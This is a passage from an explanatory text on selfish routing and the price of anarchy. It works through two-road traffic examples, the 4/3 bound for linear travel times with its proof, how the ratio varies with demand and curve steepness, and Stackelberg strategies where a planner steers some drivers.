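The number of drivers who must move does not depend on the demand N. At equilibrium both roads take the same time, t minutes. The external delay is t − a1 on the short road and t − a2 on the long road, so the marginal cost of the short road is higher by a2 − a1, however many drivers there are. Each driver who moves to the long road lowers the marginal cost of the short road by 2·b1 and raises that of the long road by 2·b2, which narrows the gap by 2·(b1 + b2). The number who must move is therefore (a2 − a1) / (2·(b1 + b2)).

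The same reasoning gives the time saved. The first driver to move saves the group a2 − a1 minutes. Each later driver saves 2·(b1 + b2) minutes less than the one before, and the last saves almost nothing. Drawn on a graph, these savings form a triangle whose height is a2 − a1 and whose base is the number of drivers moved. Its area is the total saving:

time saved = (a2 − a1)² / (4·(b1 + b2))

If the difference in travel time between the two roads when empty doubles, twice as many drivers have to move and the saving is four times as large. If each extra driver slows the roads more, fewer drivers have to move to close the gap, and the saving is smaller.

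At the optimum, the long road is always slower than the short one by (a2 − a1)/2 minutes, which is half the difference between their travel times when empty. In both examples the gap is 10 minutes. Any driver on the long road could therefore save time by switching, so the optimum will not last if drivers are free to choose.

*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) gives formulas for any number of parallel roads with straight-line travel times. When the same roads are in use at the equilibrium and at the optimum, the optimum lies exactly halfway between the equilibrium and a proportional split, in which each road's share of drivers is proportional to the number of extra cars it can take before it slows by a minute. Selfish drivers would divide this way if all the roads were equally quick when empty. In Example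 B the two roads slow equally, so the proportional split puts 3,000 drivers on the short road, while the equilibrium puts 5,000 there and the optimum 4,000. In Example A the long road can take any number of cars without slowing, so the proportional split leaves the short road empty, and the optimum of 2,000 is halfway between 0 and the equilibrium of 4,000.

### Who gains and who loses in the two examples

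In Example A, travel times on the empty roads differ by 20 minutes and b1 + b2 is 1/200, so 2,000 drivers have to move to the long road. That leaves 2,000 on the short road, which then takes 20 minutes, while the long road still takes 30. The total is 160,000 vehicle-minutes, 20,000 less than at equilibrium, and the average trip falls from 30 minutes to 26 minutes and 40 seconds. The 2,000 drivers who stay on the short road save 10 minutes each, and the other 4,000 still travel for 30 minutes.

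In Example B, b1 + b2 is 1/100, so only 1,000 drivers have to move. The short road then takes 30 minutes and the long road 40, for a total of 200,000 vehicle-minutes, compared with 210,000 at equilibrium. The 4,000 drivers on the short road save five minutes each, or 20,000 minutes in all. The 2,000 on the long road lose five minutes each, or 10,000 minutes in all. Half of the drivers who lose time were already on the long road, which the newcomers slowed down.

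In general, moving m drivers to the long road makes the short road b1·m minutes quicker and the long road b2·m minutes slower. A better split therefore leaves no one worse off only if the extra traffic does not slow the long road. That may be nearly true of a motorway with plenty of spare capacity. On most other roads, total travel time falls but drivers on the long road take longer, and a planner has to decide who they should be and whether to compensate them.

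Drivers may object even when none of them is worse off. *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria* simulates a main road and a bypass, with a control system that aimed for a target number of vehicles.

With a target of 30 vehicles, the 2009 study found average times of 120 seconds on the main road and 119 on the bypass, close to an equilibrium. A target of 25 brought the result closer to the optimum, with 111 seconds on the main road and still 119 on the bypass. Drivers on the bypass were no worse off than before, but they could now see that others had a quicker trip, and the study concludes that they could justifiably call the routing unfair.

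### How the numbers change with demand

The formulas for the equilibrium, the number of drivers to move and the time saved hold only when both roads are in use at equilibrium, which in both examples requires more than 4,000 drivers. Christodoulou and his co-authors distinguish two ranges of demand below that level. With up to 2,000 drivers, total travel time is lowest when everyone takes the short road. Between 2,000 and 4,000, sending some drivers the long way would reduce the total.

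| Drivers in all | A: drivers to move | A: vehicle-minutes saved | B: drivers to move | B: vehicle-minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 12,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The total time that selfish choice wastes therefore stops growing once drivers begin to use the long road voluntarily, and the average waste per driver then falls as the number of drivers rises. In Example A the optimum saves an average of five minutes per driver with 4,000 drivers, but only 1 minute and 40 seconds with 12,000.

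So a planner who knows the two roads can work out how many drivers to move without an accurate count of the traffic. A rule that moves a fixed share of drivers is less reliable when traffic varies. In Example B with 6,000 drivers, it is best to move one in five of those on the short road. With 12,000 drivers, 8,000 take the short road at equilibrium, and the same rule would move 1,600 of them where 1,000 would be best, achieving 64 per cent of the possible saving.

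Roughgarden and Tardos prove that in whole networks with straight-line travel times, halving the equilibrium traffic on every road gives the system optimum for half as many drivers. This holds because the marginal cost with x drivers on a road, a + 2·b·x, equals the travel time with 2x drivers. In Example A, the equilibrium for 12,000 drivers has 4,000 on the short road and 8,000 on the long one, so the optimum for 6,000 drivers has 2,000 on the short road and 4,000 on the long one.

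Cominetti and colleagues use this relation to derive a version of the constant saving for networks with one origin and one destination. Once demand is so high that further growth no longer changes which routes are quickest, total travel time at equilibrium exceeds the optimum by a fixed number of vehicle-minutes.

### When nobody has to move

The equilibrium and the optimum coincide whenever the two roads have equal external delays at the split that makes their travel times equal. This happens, for example, when the roads are identical, as in the experiment with language-model agents.

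With straight-line travel times, the formula for the number of drivers who must move gives zero if the two roads are equally quick when empty, even if one slows much faster than the other. Suppose both roads take 20 minutes when empty, and that one slows by a minute for every 200 drivers and the other by a minute for every 400. Of 6,000 drivers, 2,000 will take the first road and 4,000 the other. Both roads then take 30 minutes, the external delay is 10 minutes on each, and no other split gives a lower total travel time. Roughgarden and Tardos show that drivers' own choices also minimise total travel time in any network where the travel time on every road is proportional to its traffic.

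When travel time does not rise in a straight line with traffic, the equilibrium split may not minimise total travel time, even if both roads take equally long when empty. Suppose that both roads take 20 minutes when empty and 30 at equilibrium, but that the delay grows in proportion to traffic on one and with the fourth power of traffic on the other. At equilibrium, each driver adds a total of 10 minutes to other drivers' travel times on the first road and 40 minutes on the second. The first driver to move from the second road to the first would therefore cut total travel time by 30 minutes.

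### Most of the saving comes from the first moves

Because each driver who moves saves less than the one before, a planner can get most of the benefit without moving everyone. If a planner moves a fraction f of the required drivers, the savings still to be had form a smaller triangle, with its height and base both reduced to 1 − f of the original. Its area is (1 − f)² of the whole, so the share of the saving already achieved is

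1 − (1 − f)² = 2f − f²

| Share of the required drivers moved | A: drivers moved | A: vehicle-minutes saved | B: drivers moved | B: vehicle-minutes saved | Share of the full saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 3,800 | 100 | 1,900 | 19% |
| 25% | 500 | 8,750 | 250 | 4,375 | 44% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 15,000 | 500 | 7,500 | 75% |
| 100% | 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 150% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 75% |
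| 200% | 4,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |

In Example A, the first 200 drivers to move save the group an average of 19 minutes per driver, and the last 200 save an average of one minute per driver. Moving too many drivers wastes as much time as moving too few by the same number, so moving twice the optimal number gives the same total travel time as at equilibrium.

When travel time rises along a curve, the first drivers to move can account for even more of the saving. Suppose the short road in Example A still takes 10 minutes when empty and 30 with 4,000 drivers, but the delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. The equilibrium is unchanged, but the first driver to move now saves the group 80 minutes instead of 20. Reaching the optimum requires about 1,325 drivers to move and saves about 42,800 vehicle-minutes. The first half of the moves achieves 80 per cent of that saving, and the first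 tenth achieves 23 per cent.

A modest programme can therefore be worthwhile, and there is little reason to insist on the exact optimum. Stopping early also means a shorter trip for drivers on the long road. In Example B, moving 500 drivers instead of 1,000 gives up a quarter of the saving, but the long road then takes 37.5 minutes instead of 40.

All these figures assume that the other drivers stay on their current routes. If a planner moves 1,000 drivers to the long road in Example A and 1,000 others take their place on the short one, the saving of 15,000 vehicle-minutes is lost.

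## The price of anarchy: how large the loss can be

The 6,000 drivers in Example A lose 20,000 vehicle-minutes by choosing their own routes, and those in Example B lose 10,000. The prices of anarchy are therefore 180,000 / 160,000 = 1.125 and 210,000 / 200,000 = 1.05. Different roads or a different number of drivers can produce a much higher ratio. The maximum ratio depends mainly on how sharply travel times rise with traffic, and hardly at all on the layout of the network.

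### Pigou's network

The standard bad case is Pigou's network, a commute where drivers choose between a highway that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. At the user equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and spends an hour on it, so total travel time is 1, counting all drivers as one unit of traffic.

With a fraction x on the narrow road, the total is

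x · x + (1 − x) · 1

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Example A has a similar structure, but its short road takes 10 minutes even when empty. With 4,000 drivers, everyone takes the short road and spends 30 minutes on it, while the best split would reduce the average to 25 minutes, so the ratio is 1.2. Coordination can reduce the 20 minutes of congestion delay but not the 10 minutes the trip takes on an empty road.

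### Why 4/3 is the limit for straight-line travel times

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 on any network where each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic, however many roads, origins and destinations the network has. *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, contains a proof that needs little more than the area of a triangle.

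Suppose each road takes a + b·x minutes when x drivers use it, where a and b can differ between roads. Let f be the number of drivers on a road at the user equilibrium and g the number at the system optimum. Let T_UE and T_SO be the corresponding total travel times, and let Σ denote the sum over all roads.

Suppose that every road's travel time stayed at its equilibrium value, a + b·f, whatever the drivers did. Each driver is already on the quickest route at those times, so no rearrangement could lower the total. The optimal arrangement is one such rearrangement, so

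T_UE = Σ (a + b·f)·f ≤ Σ (a + b·f)·g

In reality, a road with g drivers takes a + b·g minutes, which differs from the equilibrium time by b·(f − g). Splitting off that difference gives

T_UE ≤ Σ (a + b·g)·g + Σ b·(f − g)·g = T_SO + Σ b·(f − g)·g

The last sum cannot be large. The numbers f − g and g add up to f, and the product of two numbers with a given sum is largest when they are equal, so (f − g)·g is at most f²/4. (If g is larger than f, the product is negative.) Each term is therefore at most b·f²/4, which is at most a quarter of (a + b·f)·f, the total time that drivers spend on that road at equilibrium. Adding up the roads,

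T_UE ≤ T_SO + T_UE/4

Three quarters of T_UE is therefore at most T_SO, which makes the ratio at most 4/3.

The same step can be shown on a graph of travel time against traffic. There, b·(f − g)·g is the area of a rectangle that fits between the road's sloping line and the horizontal line at its equilibrium time. This rectangle covers at most half of the triangle between the two lines, and the triangle covers at most half of the larger rectangle whose area is the road's total travel time.

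In Example A, with 6,000 drivers, f is 4,000 and g is 2,000 on the short road, so selfish choice wastes b·(f − g)·g = 20,000 driver-minutes. The limit, a quarter of the equilibrium total, is 45,000. The waste falls short of this by 10,000 because the short road takes 10 minutes even when empty, and by another 15,000 because 2,000 drivers are already on the long road, where they delay nobody. Pigou's network has neither feature, which is why it reaches the limit.

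Roughgarden and Tardos's original proof is longer. It adds the drivers in two halves and starts from the fact that halving the equilibrium traffic on every road gives the optimum for half as many drivers. Their total travel time is at least T_UE/4, because there are half as many of them and each trip takes at least half as long as at the full equilibrium. With the traffic halved, the marginal cost of every route in use equals the route's travel time at the full equilibrium, so the other half of the drivers add at least T_UE/2 to the total. In Pigou's network the two parts are exactly 1/4 and 1/2.

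Beckmann's potential gives a weaker limit with a shorter proof. When each route's travel time is a straight-line function of its flow, the potential of any split is at least half its total travel time and never more than the whole. T_UE is therefore at most twice the potential at equilibrium. The equilibrium has the lowest potential of all splits, so its potential is no more than the optimum's, which is at most T_SO. It follows that T_UE is at most twice T_SO. This result was new when Roughgarden and Tardos published it, but the true limit is much lower than 2.

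Braess's paradox also stays within the limit. In Braess's network, the new link raises every trip from 90 minutes to two hours, a ratio of exactly 4/3. When travel time is a straight-line function of traffic, closing roads can never save more than a quarter of total travel time.

### Steeper curves allow larger losses

Suppose that the narrow road in Pigou's network takes x^p hours instead of x, with p above 1. It is quicker than before at every traffic level short of the full one, but it still takes an hour when everyone uses it. The equilibrium is the same, with a total of 1. The marginal cost of the narrow road is (p + 1)·x^p, and setting this equal to the highway's constant 1 gives the optimal share of drivers on the narrow road:

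x = (p + 1)^(−1/p)

Total travel time at the optimum is then 1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p), and the price of anarchy is

1 / (1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p))

| Power p | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Average trip at the optimum, minutes | Average trip at equilibrium, minutes | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.0 | 60 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 58% | 36.9 | 60 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 63% | 31.7 | 60 | 1.90 |
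| 4 | 67% | 27.9 | 60 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 79% | 17.1 | 60 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 95% | 3.3 | 60 | 18.3 |

When p = 100, the narrow road takes almost no time until nearly every driver is on it. Sending fewer than 5 per cent of the drivers to the highway cuts everyone else's trip from an hour to 36 seconds. As p grows, the average trip at the optimum shrinks towards zero while the equilibrium trip stays at an hour, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit if travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic.

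Roughgarden (2002) proved in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that the formula gives the exact maximum price of anarchy for all networks whose travel times are polynomials of degree at most p without negative coefficients. The US Bureau of Public Roads travel-time formula usually has a fourth power, so p = 4 and the maximum is 2.15.

The short proof also works for such curves if the quarter is replaced by β, the largest share of a road's total travel time that a rectangle above the curve can fill. The limit then becomes 1/(1 − β). For a fourth-power curve, β is about 0.535.

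Roughgarden also worked out the limit for roads that behave like a queue, where the travel time is 1/(u − x) and grows without bound as traffic x approaches the capacity u. The limit depends on how large the total traffic is relative to the capacity of the smallest road. If total traffic is at most 75 per cent of that capacity, the price of anarchy is at most 1.5. At 99 per cent it can reach 5.5.

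### A lower limit when the empty trip already takes a while

In Pigou's network and its steeper versions, the narrow road takes no time when empty. Real roads take time even when empty, and few commuters need more than twice as long at rush hour as at night. Correa and colleagues cite a 2005 study by the Texas Transportation Institute, which found that a rush-hour trip in Los Angeles, then the most congested city in the United States, took 1.75 times as long as the same trip on empty roads. The average for very large American urban areas was 1.48.

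If every road's empty travel time is at least a share η of its equilibrium time, the limit falls to

1 / (1 − (1 − η)·β)

When congestion at most doubles the time on each road, η is 1/2. The limit then falls from 2.15 to 1.37 for the fourth-power formula, and from 1.33 to 1.14 for straight lines. For curves of any shape, the ratio cannot exceed 1/η, which is 2 here. Correa and colleagues report earlier computations on several realistic networks, in which the highest ratio was 1.15.

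Example A reaches this refined limit when it has 4,000 drivers. Its short road takes 10 minutes when empty and 30 at equilibrium, so η is 1/3 and the limit is 1/(1 − (2/3)·(1/4)) = 1.2. No network with straight-line travel times and the same η can have a higher price of anarchy.

### Why two parallel roads are enough

The short proof does not depend on the network's layout. The loss from each road depends only on that road's curve and traffic, and the total loss is at most the sum of these losses. A complicated network therefore cannot have a higher ratio than the bound set by its worst road.

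Two roads are enough to attain that ratio. The first has the travel-time curve for which the share β is largest, and the number of drivers equals the amount of traffic at which β reaches that maximum. The second road always takes as long as the first does with all of them on it. At equilibrium every driver chooses the first road, while the optimum moves some of them to the second without slowing it. Every inequality in the proof then becomes an equality. Pigou's network is built this way, and Roughgarden used the same construction to show that two parallel roads attain the maximum for any family of travel-time functions that includes the constant ones and whose marginal costs never fall.

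Without a flat road, two roads may not produce the largest possible loss, but Roughgarden showed that many parallel roads can replace the flat one. If traffic spreads over enough of them, none slows noticeably, and together they act like one flat road. This requires roads with every possible empty travel time. If the only roads available take 1 + x minutes, for example, traffic splits evenly among parallel roads and selfish choice causes no loss. Roughgarden then joined several such roads end to end to make routes with different empty travel times.

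This conclusion depends on treating traffic as a continuous flow. George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that the limit on the price of anarchy rises to 5/2 when traffic consists of whole vehicles and travel times increase linearly with traffic. In that case, general networks can have a higher price of anarchy than parallel roads.

Roughgarden's theorem concerns only the worst case. It doesn't imply that the ratio for a city with 500 junctions is near 4/3, or that it equals the ratio of any particular pair of roads there. The theorem is useful because it rules out much greater waste in complicated networks than two roads can produce, since the worst case already occurs when drivers overfill a good road beside a poorer one.

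### Comparing the equilibrium with an optimum for more traffic

The ratio has no upper limit for arbitrary travel-time curves, so Roughgarden and Tardos also compared the equilibrium with the best possible routing of twice as many drivers. They proved that total travel time at equilibrium is never greater than under that routing. This holds on every network, as long as each road's travel time is continuous and never falls as traffic grows.

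To see why, suppose that no road could be quicker than it is at equilibrium. A road with fewer drivers would still take its equilibrium time, and a road with more drivers would slow down as usual. Every route would then take at least as long as the equilibrium trip, so twice as many drivers would need at least 2·T_UE in total. Real roads can be quicker than this, but only when they carry fewer drivers than at equilibrium, and each of those drivers saves at most the road's equilibrium time. The combined saving on a road is therefore at most the total time that drivers spend on it at equilibrium. Over the whole network the saving is at most T_UE, so twice as many drivers still need at least T_UE.

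In Example A the comparison is far from tight, since 6,000 selfish drivers spend 180,000 vehicle-minutes and 12,000 drivers would spend at least 340,000. It is nearly tight in Pigou's network when the power p is very high. The best routing of two units of traffic sends almost one unit along the narrow road, where the trip takes hardly any time, and slightly more than one unit along the highway, for a total just above 1. The total for one unit of selfish traffic is 1.

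With gentler curves, a smaller increase in traffic is enough to make the total time under the best routing at least as large as the original equilibrium total. For straight lines, Correa and colleagues show that 25 per cent more drivers is enough. Pigou's network again meets the limit exactly, because the best routing of 1.25 units puts half a unit on the narrow road and three quarters on the highway, for a total of 1/4 + 3/4 = 1, which equals the equilibrium total for one unit. For the fourth-power formula, the figure is about 54 per cent.

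Roughgarden and Tardos conclude that, for roads that behave like queues, doubling the capacity of every road and letting drivers choose their own routes works at least as well as keeping the old roads and routing everyone optimally. This is useful advice for computer networks, where capacity is often cheap. City streets are harder to widen, and wider streets would probably attract new trips, which the model leaves out.

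### How the ratio changes with the number of drivers

The limits above are for the worst number of drivers as well as the worst roads. On a given pair of roads, the ratio can be anywhere between 1 and its peak, depending on how many drivers there are.

| Drivers | A: minutes per driver at equilibrium | A: price of anarchy | B: minutes per driver at equilibrium | B: price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
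| 2,000 | 20 | 1.000 | 20 | 1.000 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 1.071 | 25 | 1.034 |
| 4,000 | 30 | 1.200 | 30 | 1.091 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 1.125 | 35 | 1.050 |
| 12,000 | 30 | 1.059 | 50 | 1.017 |
| 24,000 | 30 | 1.029 | 80 | 1.005 |

With up to 2,000 drivers, selfish route choice wastes no travel time. The waste grows as the number of drivers rises from 2,000 to 4,000, then stays constant. Total travel time keeps growing beyond 4,000 drivers, so the price of anarchy falls.

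The peak therefore comes at the demand at which selfish drivers are about to start using the long road. With straight-line travel times of a1 + b1·x on the short road and a2 + b2·y on the long one, its height is

peak = 1 / (1 − (1/4) · (1 − a1/a2) · b1/(b1 + b2))

The peak reaches 4/3 only if the short road takes no time when empty (a1 = 0) and the long road never slows (b2 = 0). In Example A the first condition fails and the peak is 1.2. In Example B both fail, and the peak is 12/11, or about 1.09. Compared with a bypass that never slows, one that slows as much per added car as the main road halves the share of total travel time that the best split can save at the peak.

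On larger networks with one origin, one destination and straight-line travel times, the ratio can have several peaks. Cominetti and colleagues proved that peaks occur only at break points, the levels of demand at which the set of quickest routes changes. Between break points the ratio can only rise, fall, or fall and then rise, because total travel time is a quadratic function of demand at both the equilibrium and the optimum, and the two quadratics are closely related.

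The halving relation between the two splits also explains the lower threshold in the table, because each break point of the optimum occurs at half the demand of a break point of the equilibrium. In both examples the optimum starts to use the long road at 2,000 drivers and the equilibrium at 4,000. The ratio rises smoothly from 1 at 2,000 drivers and has a sharp corner at 4,000.

Cominetti and colleagues give an example with five overlapping routes in which the ratio starts at 1 for very light traffic. As traffic grows, the ratio climbs to 1.14, falls back to exactly 1, climbs to 1.26 and eventually returns to 1 for good. The number of break points in a network can grow exponentially with the number of routes. Computing the ratio at one level of demand may therefore reveal little about the ratio when demand is 20 per cent higher.

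When travel times are curved, the ratio can peak away from a break point even with only two roads. In another of their examples, one road takes x and the other 1 + x². The ratio peaks at 1.23 at a demand of 1, when drivers begin to use the second road. It falls to exactly 1 at a demand of 3, where the equilibrium and the optimum both put 2 units on the first road and 1 on the second. It then rises to a second peak of about 1.01 at a demand of roughly 15, although the set of roads in use does not change.

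### Light and heavy traffic

In both examples the ratio is 1 for light traffic and approaches 1 for heavy traffic. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* that the ratio approaches 1 in both light and heavy traffic on every network whose travel times are polynomials, including the Bureau of Public Roads formula. The result holds with many origins and destinations as long as each pair keeps a fixed share of the traffic. If every pair has a single quickest route on empty roads, the ratio is exactly 1 below some level of demand, because all drivers take that route in both the user equilibrium and the system optimum.

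It is easiest to see why the ratio approaches 1 in heavy traffic when one route never takes longer than a fixed time, like the long road in Example A. *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and Scarsini, 2016) treats this case. Selfish drivers never spend more than that fixed time, which is 30 minutes in Example A. The best split cannot do much better on average, because the quicker road can take only a limited number of drivers before it slows down too. With 24,000 drivers, the optimum gives 2,000 of them a 20-minute trip and leaves the other 22,000 at 30 minutes. When all roads slow down with traffic, as in Example B, the ratio usually approaches 1 even faster. For the fourth-power formula, the part of the ratio above 1 shrinks at least as fast as the fourth power of demand grows, according to the overview in *A sensitivity analysis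 of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games* (Wu and Möhring, 2021).

These results do not contradict the 4/3 limit. For any number of drivers, there is a pair of roads on which the ratio is 4/3, but a pair that gives 4/3 for 4,000 drivers does not give it for 40,000. The limit is the worst case over all possible roads, whereas a planner has one set of roads and a demand that varies over the day.

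Some unusual travel times break the pattern. In one example by Colini-Baldeschi and two co-authors, the first of two parallel roads takes x minutes with x units of traffic, and the second takes x minutes rounded up to the next power of two. With slightly more than 12 units of traffic, selfish drivers put 8 on the first road and slightly more than 4 on the second. Both roads then take 8 minutes, for a total travel time of about 96. Moving just under 4 units from the first road to the second brings the second to 8 units without slowing it, and cuts the total to about 4 · 4 + 8 · 8 = 80. The ratio is 1.2, and it falls to 1 and returns to 1.2 each time traffic doubles. If the second road's time is rounded up to a power of a instead of two, the peaks reach (4 + 4a)/(4 + 3a), which approaches 4/3 for large a.

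The examples do not need jumps. The same authors prove that some exist on two roads whose travel times rise ever more steeply, and that in others the peaks grow without limit as traffic increases. In the 2017 paper, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example of three parallel roads with smooth travel times where the ratio stays above 1 at every level of traffic. Two of the travel times oscillate around a power of x, and the oscillations keep the same relative size however heavy the traffic becomes.

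A condition called regular variation rules out such cases. Roughly, it means that once traffic is heavy enough, multiplying it by a given factor multiplies a road's travel time by a nearly constant factor. Polynomials and the other formulas that traffic engineers commonly use meet the condition, so the counterexamples matter more to mathematicians than to planners. They do show that a low ratio in heavy traffic depends on the shape of the travel-time curves.

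### Many origins and destinations

Traffic between different places in a city does not grow in step, so Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, study the ratio as a function of a separate demand for each pair of origin and destination. On a graph with one axis per pair, the corners of the ratio lie on thin surfaces instead of at isolated points, provided that each road either slows with every added driver or never slows. With straight-line travel times, the surfaces are flat and divide the possible demands into finitely many cells. In any cell where selfish drivers use the same set of routes, the ratio is highest somewhere on the boundary, just as peaks occur only at break points when there is one origin and one destination.

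One of their examples, on a network that C. Fisk introduced in 1979, has three towns. The roads from A to B and from B to C each take x minutes with x drivers, and a direct road from A to C takes 90 + x. Suppose 30 drivers go from A to B, 30 from B to C and 15 from A to C. At user equilibrium, the 15 through drivers all go via B, so the roads from A to B and from B to C each carry 45 drivers and take 45 minutes. The through trip takes 90 minutes, the same as the empty direct road, and total travel time is 4,050 minutes. At the optimum, the through drivers all take the direct road, which then takes 105 minutes. They lose 15 minutes each, or 225 in all, but the 60 local drivers save 15 minutes each, or 900 in all. The total falls to 3,375 minutes, and the ratio of the two totals is 1.2, the highest in its cell.

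Here the drivers who would have to change route gain nothing by it, and the people who gain are making different trips. Traffic between one pair of places can also change the ratio for the whole network. On a standard test network modelled on Sioux Falls, with 528 pairs of places, Wang and colleagues varied the demand between one pair and found corners in the graph of the ratio that arose because drivers between two other places dropped or added a route. When they scaled all the demands together, with travel times that rise linearly with traffic, the ratio passed through 247 break points.

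### What a planner can learn from the ratio

These results limit how much travel time better routing can save with the same roads and the same trips. With straight-line travel times, even perfect control of every driver can cut total travel time by at most a quarter, so rerouting alone cannot bring an average commute of 40 minutes below 30. For the fourth-power formula, the maximum saving is 53 per cent, or 27 per cent if congestion at most doubles the time on each road. The maximum may be lower for a planner who controls only some of the drivers.

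The 4/3 limit is reached only if the quick road takes no time to drive when empty, the other road takes the same time however much traffic it carries, and traffic is at exactly the level that makes the ratio largest. This combination is unlikely, so the limit is no reason to expect savings of 25 per cent. The ratio has been proved to approach 1 in heavy traffic, but that does not imply that savings would be zero at an ordinary rush hour.

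The ratio can also mislead a planner who compares different times of day. In Example A it falls from 1.2 with 4,000 drivers to 1.06 with 12,000, yet the best split saves 20,000 vehicle-minutes in both cases. A programme that costs the same to run at either hour is therefore equally worthwhile at both. A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean that traffic flows well. With 24,000 drivers in Example B, the ratio is 1.005, but every trip takes 80 minutes, four times as long as with 2,000. Correa and colleagues attribute the problem in such conditions to lack of capacity rather than drivers' incentives.

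An estimate of the ratio for particular roads depends on how accurately the planner knows the demand and the travel-time functions. Wu and Möhring proved that the ratio changes continuously when demand and travel times change together, so small enough errors change it only slightly. If each road either never slows or slows with every added driver, the change in the ratio from a small error is at most proportional to the error. The constant of proportionality differs between networks, and the result does not cover large errors, such as assuming the wrong shape for a travel-time curve.

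A planner can easily make such an error. If the planner knows only that the short road in Example A takes 10 minutes when empty and 30 minutes with its usual 4,000 drivers, a straight line and a fourth-power curve fit equally well. With 6,000 drivers, the price of anarchy is 1.125 for the straight line and 1.31 for the curve. Timing the trip when only 2,000 drivers use the road would show which is closer to the truth, because it would take 20 minutes under the straight line and just over 11 under the curve.

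## Steering some drivers while the rest choose for themselves

A city or a navigation company can usually set the routes of only some drivers, and the others can switch when a road becomes quicker. Korilis, Lazar and Orda studied this problem in 1997 for communication networks, where a manager routes part of the traffic and users route the rest. Roughgarden's *Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (2001) introduced the version that most later work uses. A planner controls a share β of the drivers and fixes their routes first, then the remaining drivers choose selfishly and reach an equilibrium among themselves. Theorists call this Stackelberg routing, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm commits first and the others respond.

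### Selfish drivers refill the short road

If a planner moves 1,000 of the 4,000 drivers on the short road in Example A to the long road and keeps them there, the short road takes 25 minutes instead of 30. Selfish drivers on the long road then start switching to the short road. They stop when it again has 4,000 drivers and takes 30 minutes, so the planner has changed which drivers use each road but not how many.

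Selfish drivers refill the short road until none of them remain on the long road. In Example A, refilling stops once the planner steers 2,000 drivers to the long road, because the other 4,000 are then all on the short road. Every further steered driver reduces the traffic on the short road for good. To bring it down to the optimal 2,000, the planner has to steer 4,000 drivers, twice as many as if the others did not react. In Example B, the first 1,000 steered drivers change nothing, and reaching the optimum takes 2,000 in total.

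| Steered drivers, used as well as possible | A: drivers on the short road | A: total, vehicle-minutes | B: drivers on the short road | B: total, vehicle-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 180,000 | 5,000 | 210,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 180,000 | 5,000 | 210,000 |
| 1,500 | 4,000 | 180,000 | 4,500 | 202,500 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 180,000 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 165,000 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
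| 4,000 | 2,000 | 160,000 | 4,000 | 200,000 |

The number of steered drivers needed for the optimum is the number who choose the long road anyway plus the number who have to move. These two numbers happen to be equal in both examples, which is why the requirement doubles. With straight-line travel times, the least number that helps and the number that yields the optimum are

steered drivers needed for any gain = (b1·N − (a2 − a1)) / (b1 + b2)

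steered drivers needed for the optimum = (2·b1·N − (a2 − a1)) / (2·(b1 + b2))

Both numbers grow with demand, whereas the number who have to move when nobody reacts does not.

| Drivers in all | A: share needed for any gain | A: share needed for the optimum | B: share needed for any gain | B: share needed for the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 6,000 | 33% | 67% | 17% | 33% |
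| 12,000 | 67% | 83% | 33% | 42% |
| 24,000 | 83% | 92% | 42% | 46% |

Steering works best when the long road is nearly empty, because few drivers there can switch to the short road and replace those steered away. With 4,000 drivers in Example A, steering reduces total travel time from the first driver. With 24,000, a planner who controls four drivers in five saves no time, although the possible saving is 20,000 vehicle-minutes in both cases.

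### The least share that helps and the least share that is enough

Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis (2005), in *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games*, proved two results for any number of parallel roads. If the planner puts no more drivers on any road than it carries at the user equilibrium, the result is the same equilibrium, because the selfish drivers can fill every road to its equilibrium level, where none of them gains by switching. If the planner puts at least the equilibrium number on some road, no selfish driver joins that road, whatever the planner does elsewhere.

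To have any effect, a planner must therefore put more drivers on some road than would choose it anyway. For parallel roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, Sharma and Williamson worked out the smallest share of drivers a planner must steer to reduce total travel time. It equals the smallest equilibrium traffic on any road that would carry more at the system optimum. With two roads, that is the equilibrium traffic on the long road.

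For the least share that yields the optimum, Kaporis and his co-authors gave an algorithm:

1. Calculate the optimum and the user equilibrium.
2. On every road that carries too few drivers at the equilibrium, place the optimal number of steered drivers.
3. Set those roads aside and calculate the equilibrium of the remaining drivers on the remaining roads.
4. Repeat until that equilibrium matches the optimum.

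One example has five roads that behave like queues, with capacities of 0.6, 0.24, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 and a total traffic of 1. At equilibrium, three roads carry less than their optimal traffic, and filling them to that level takes 36 per cent of the drivers. The fifth road was slightly over its optimum at first, but with fewer drivers left to choose between the other two roads, it now falls below. Filling it brings the steered share to 59.8 per cent. The remaining road, with capacity 0.6, then has exactly its optimal traffic without any steering.

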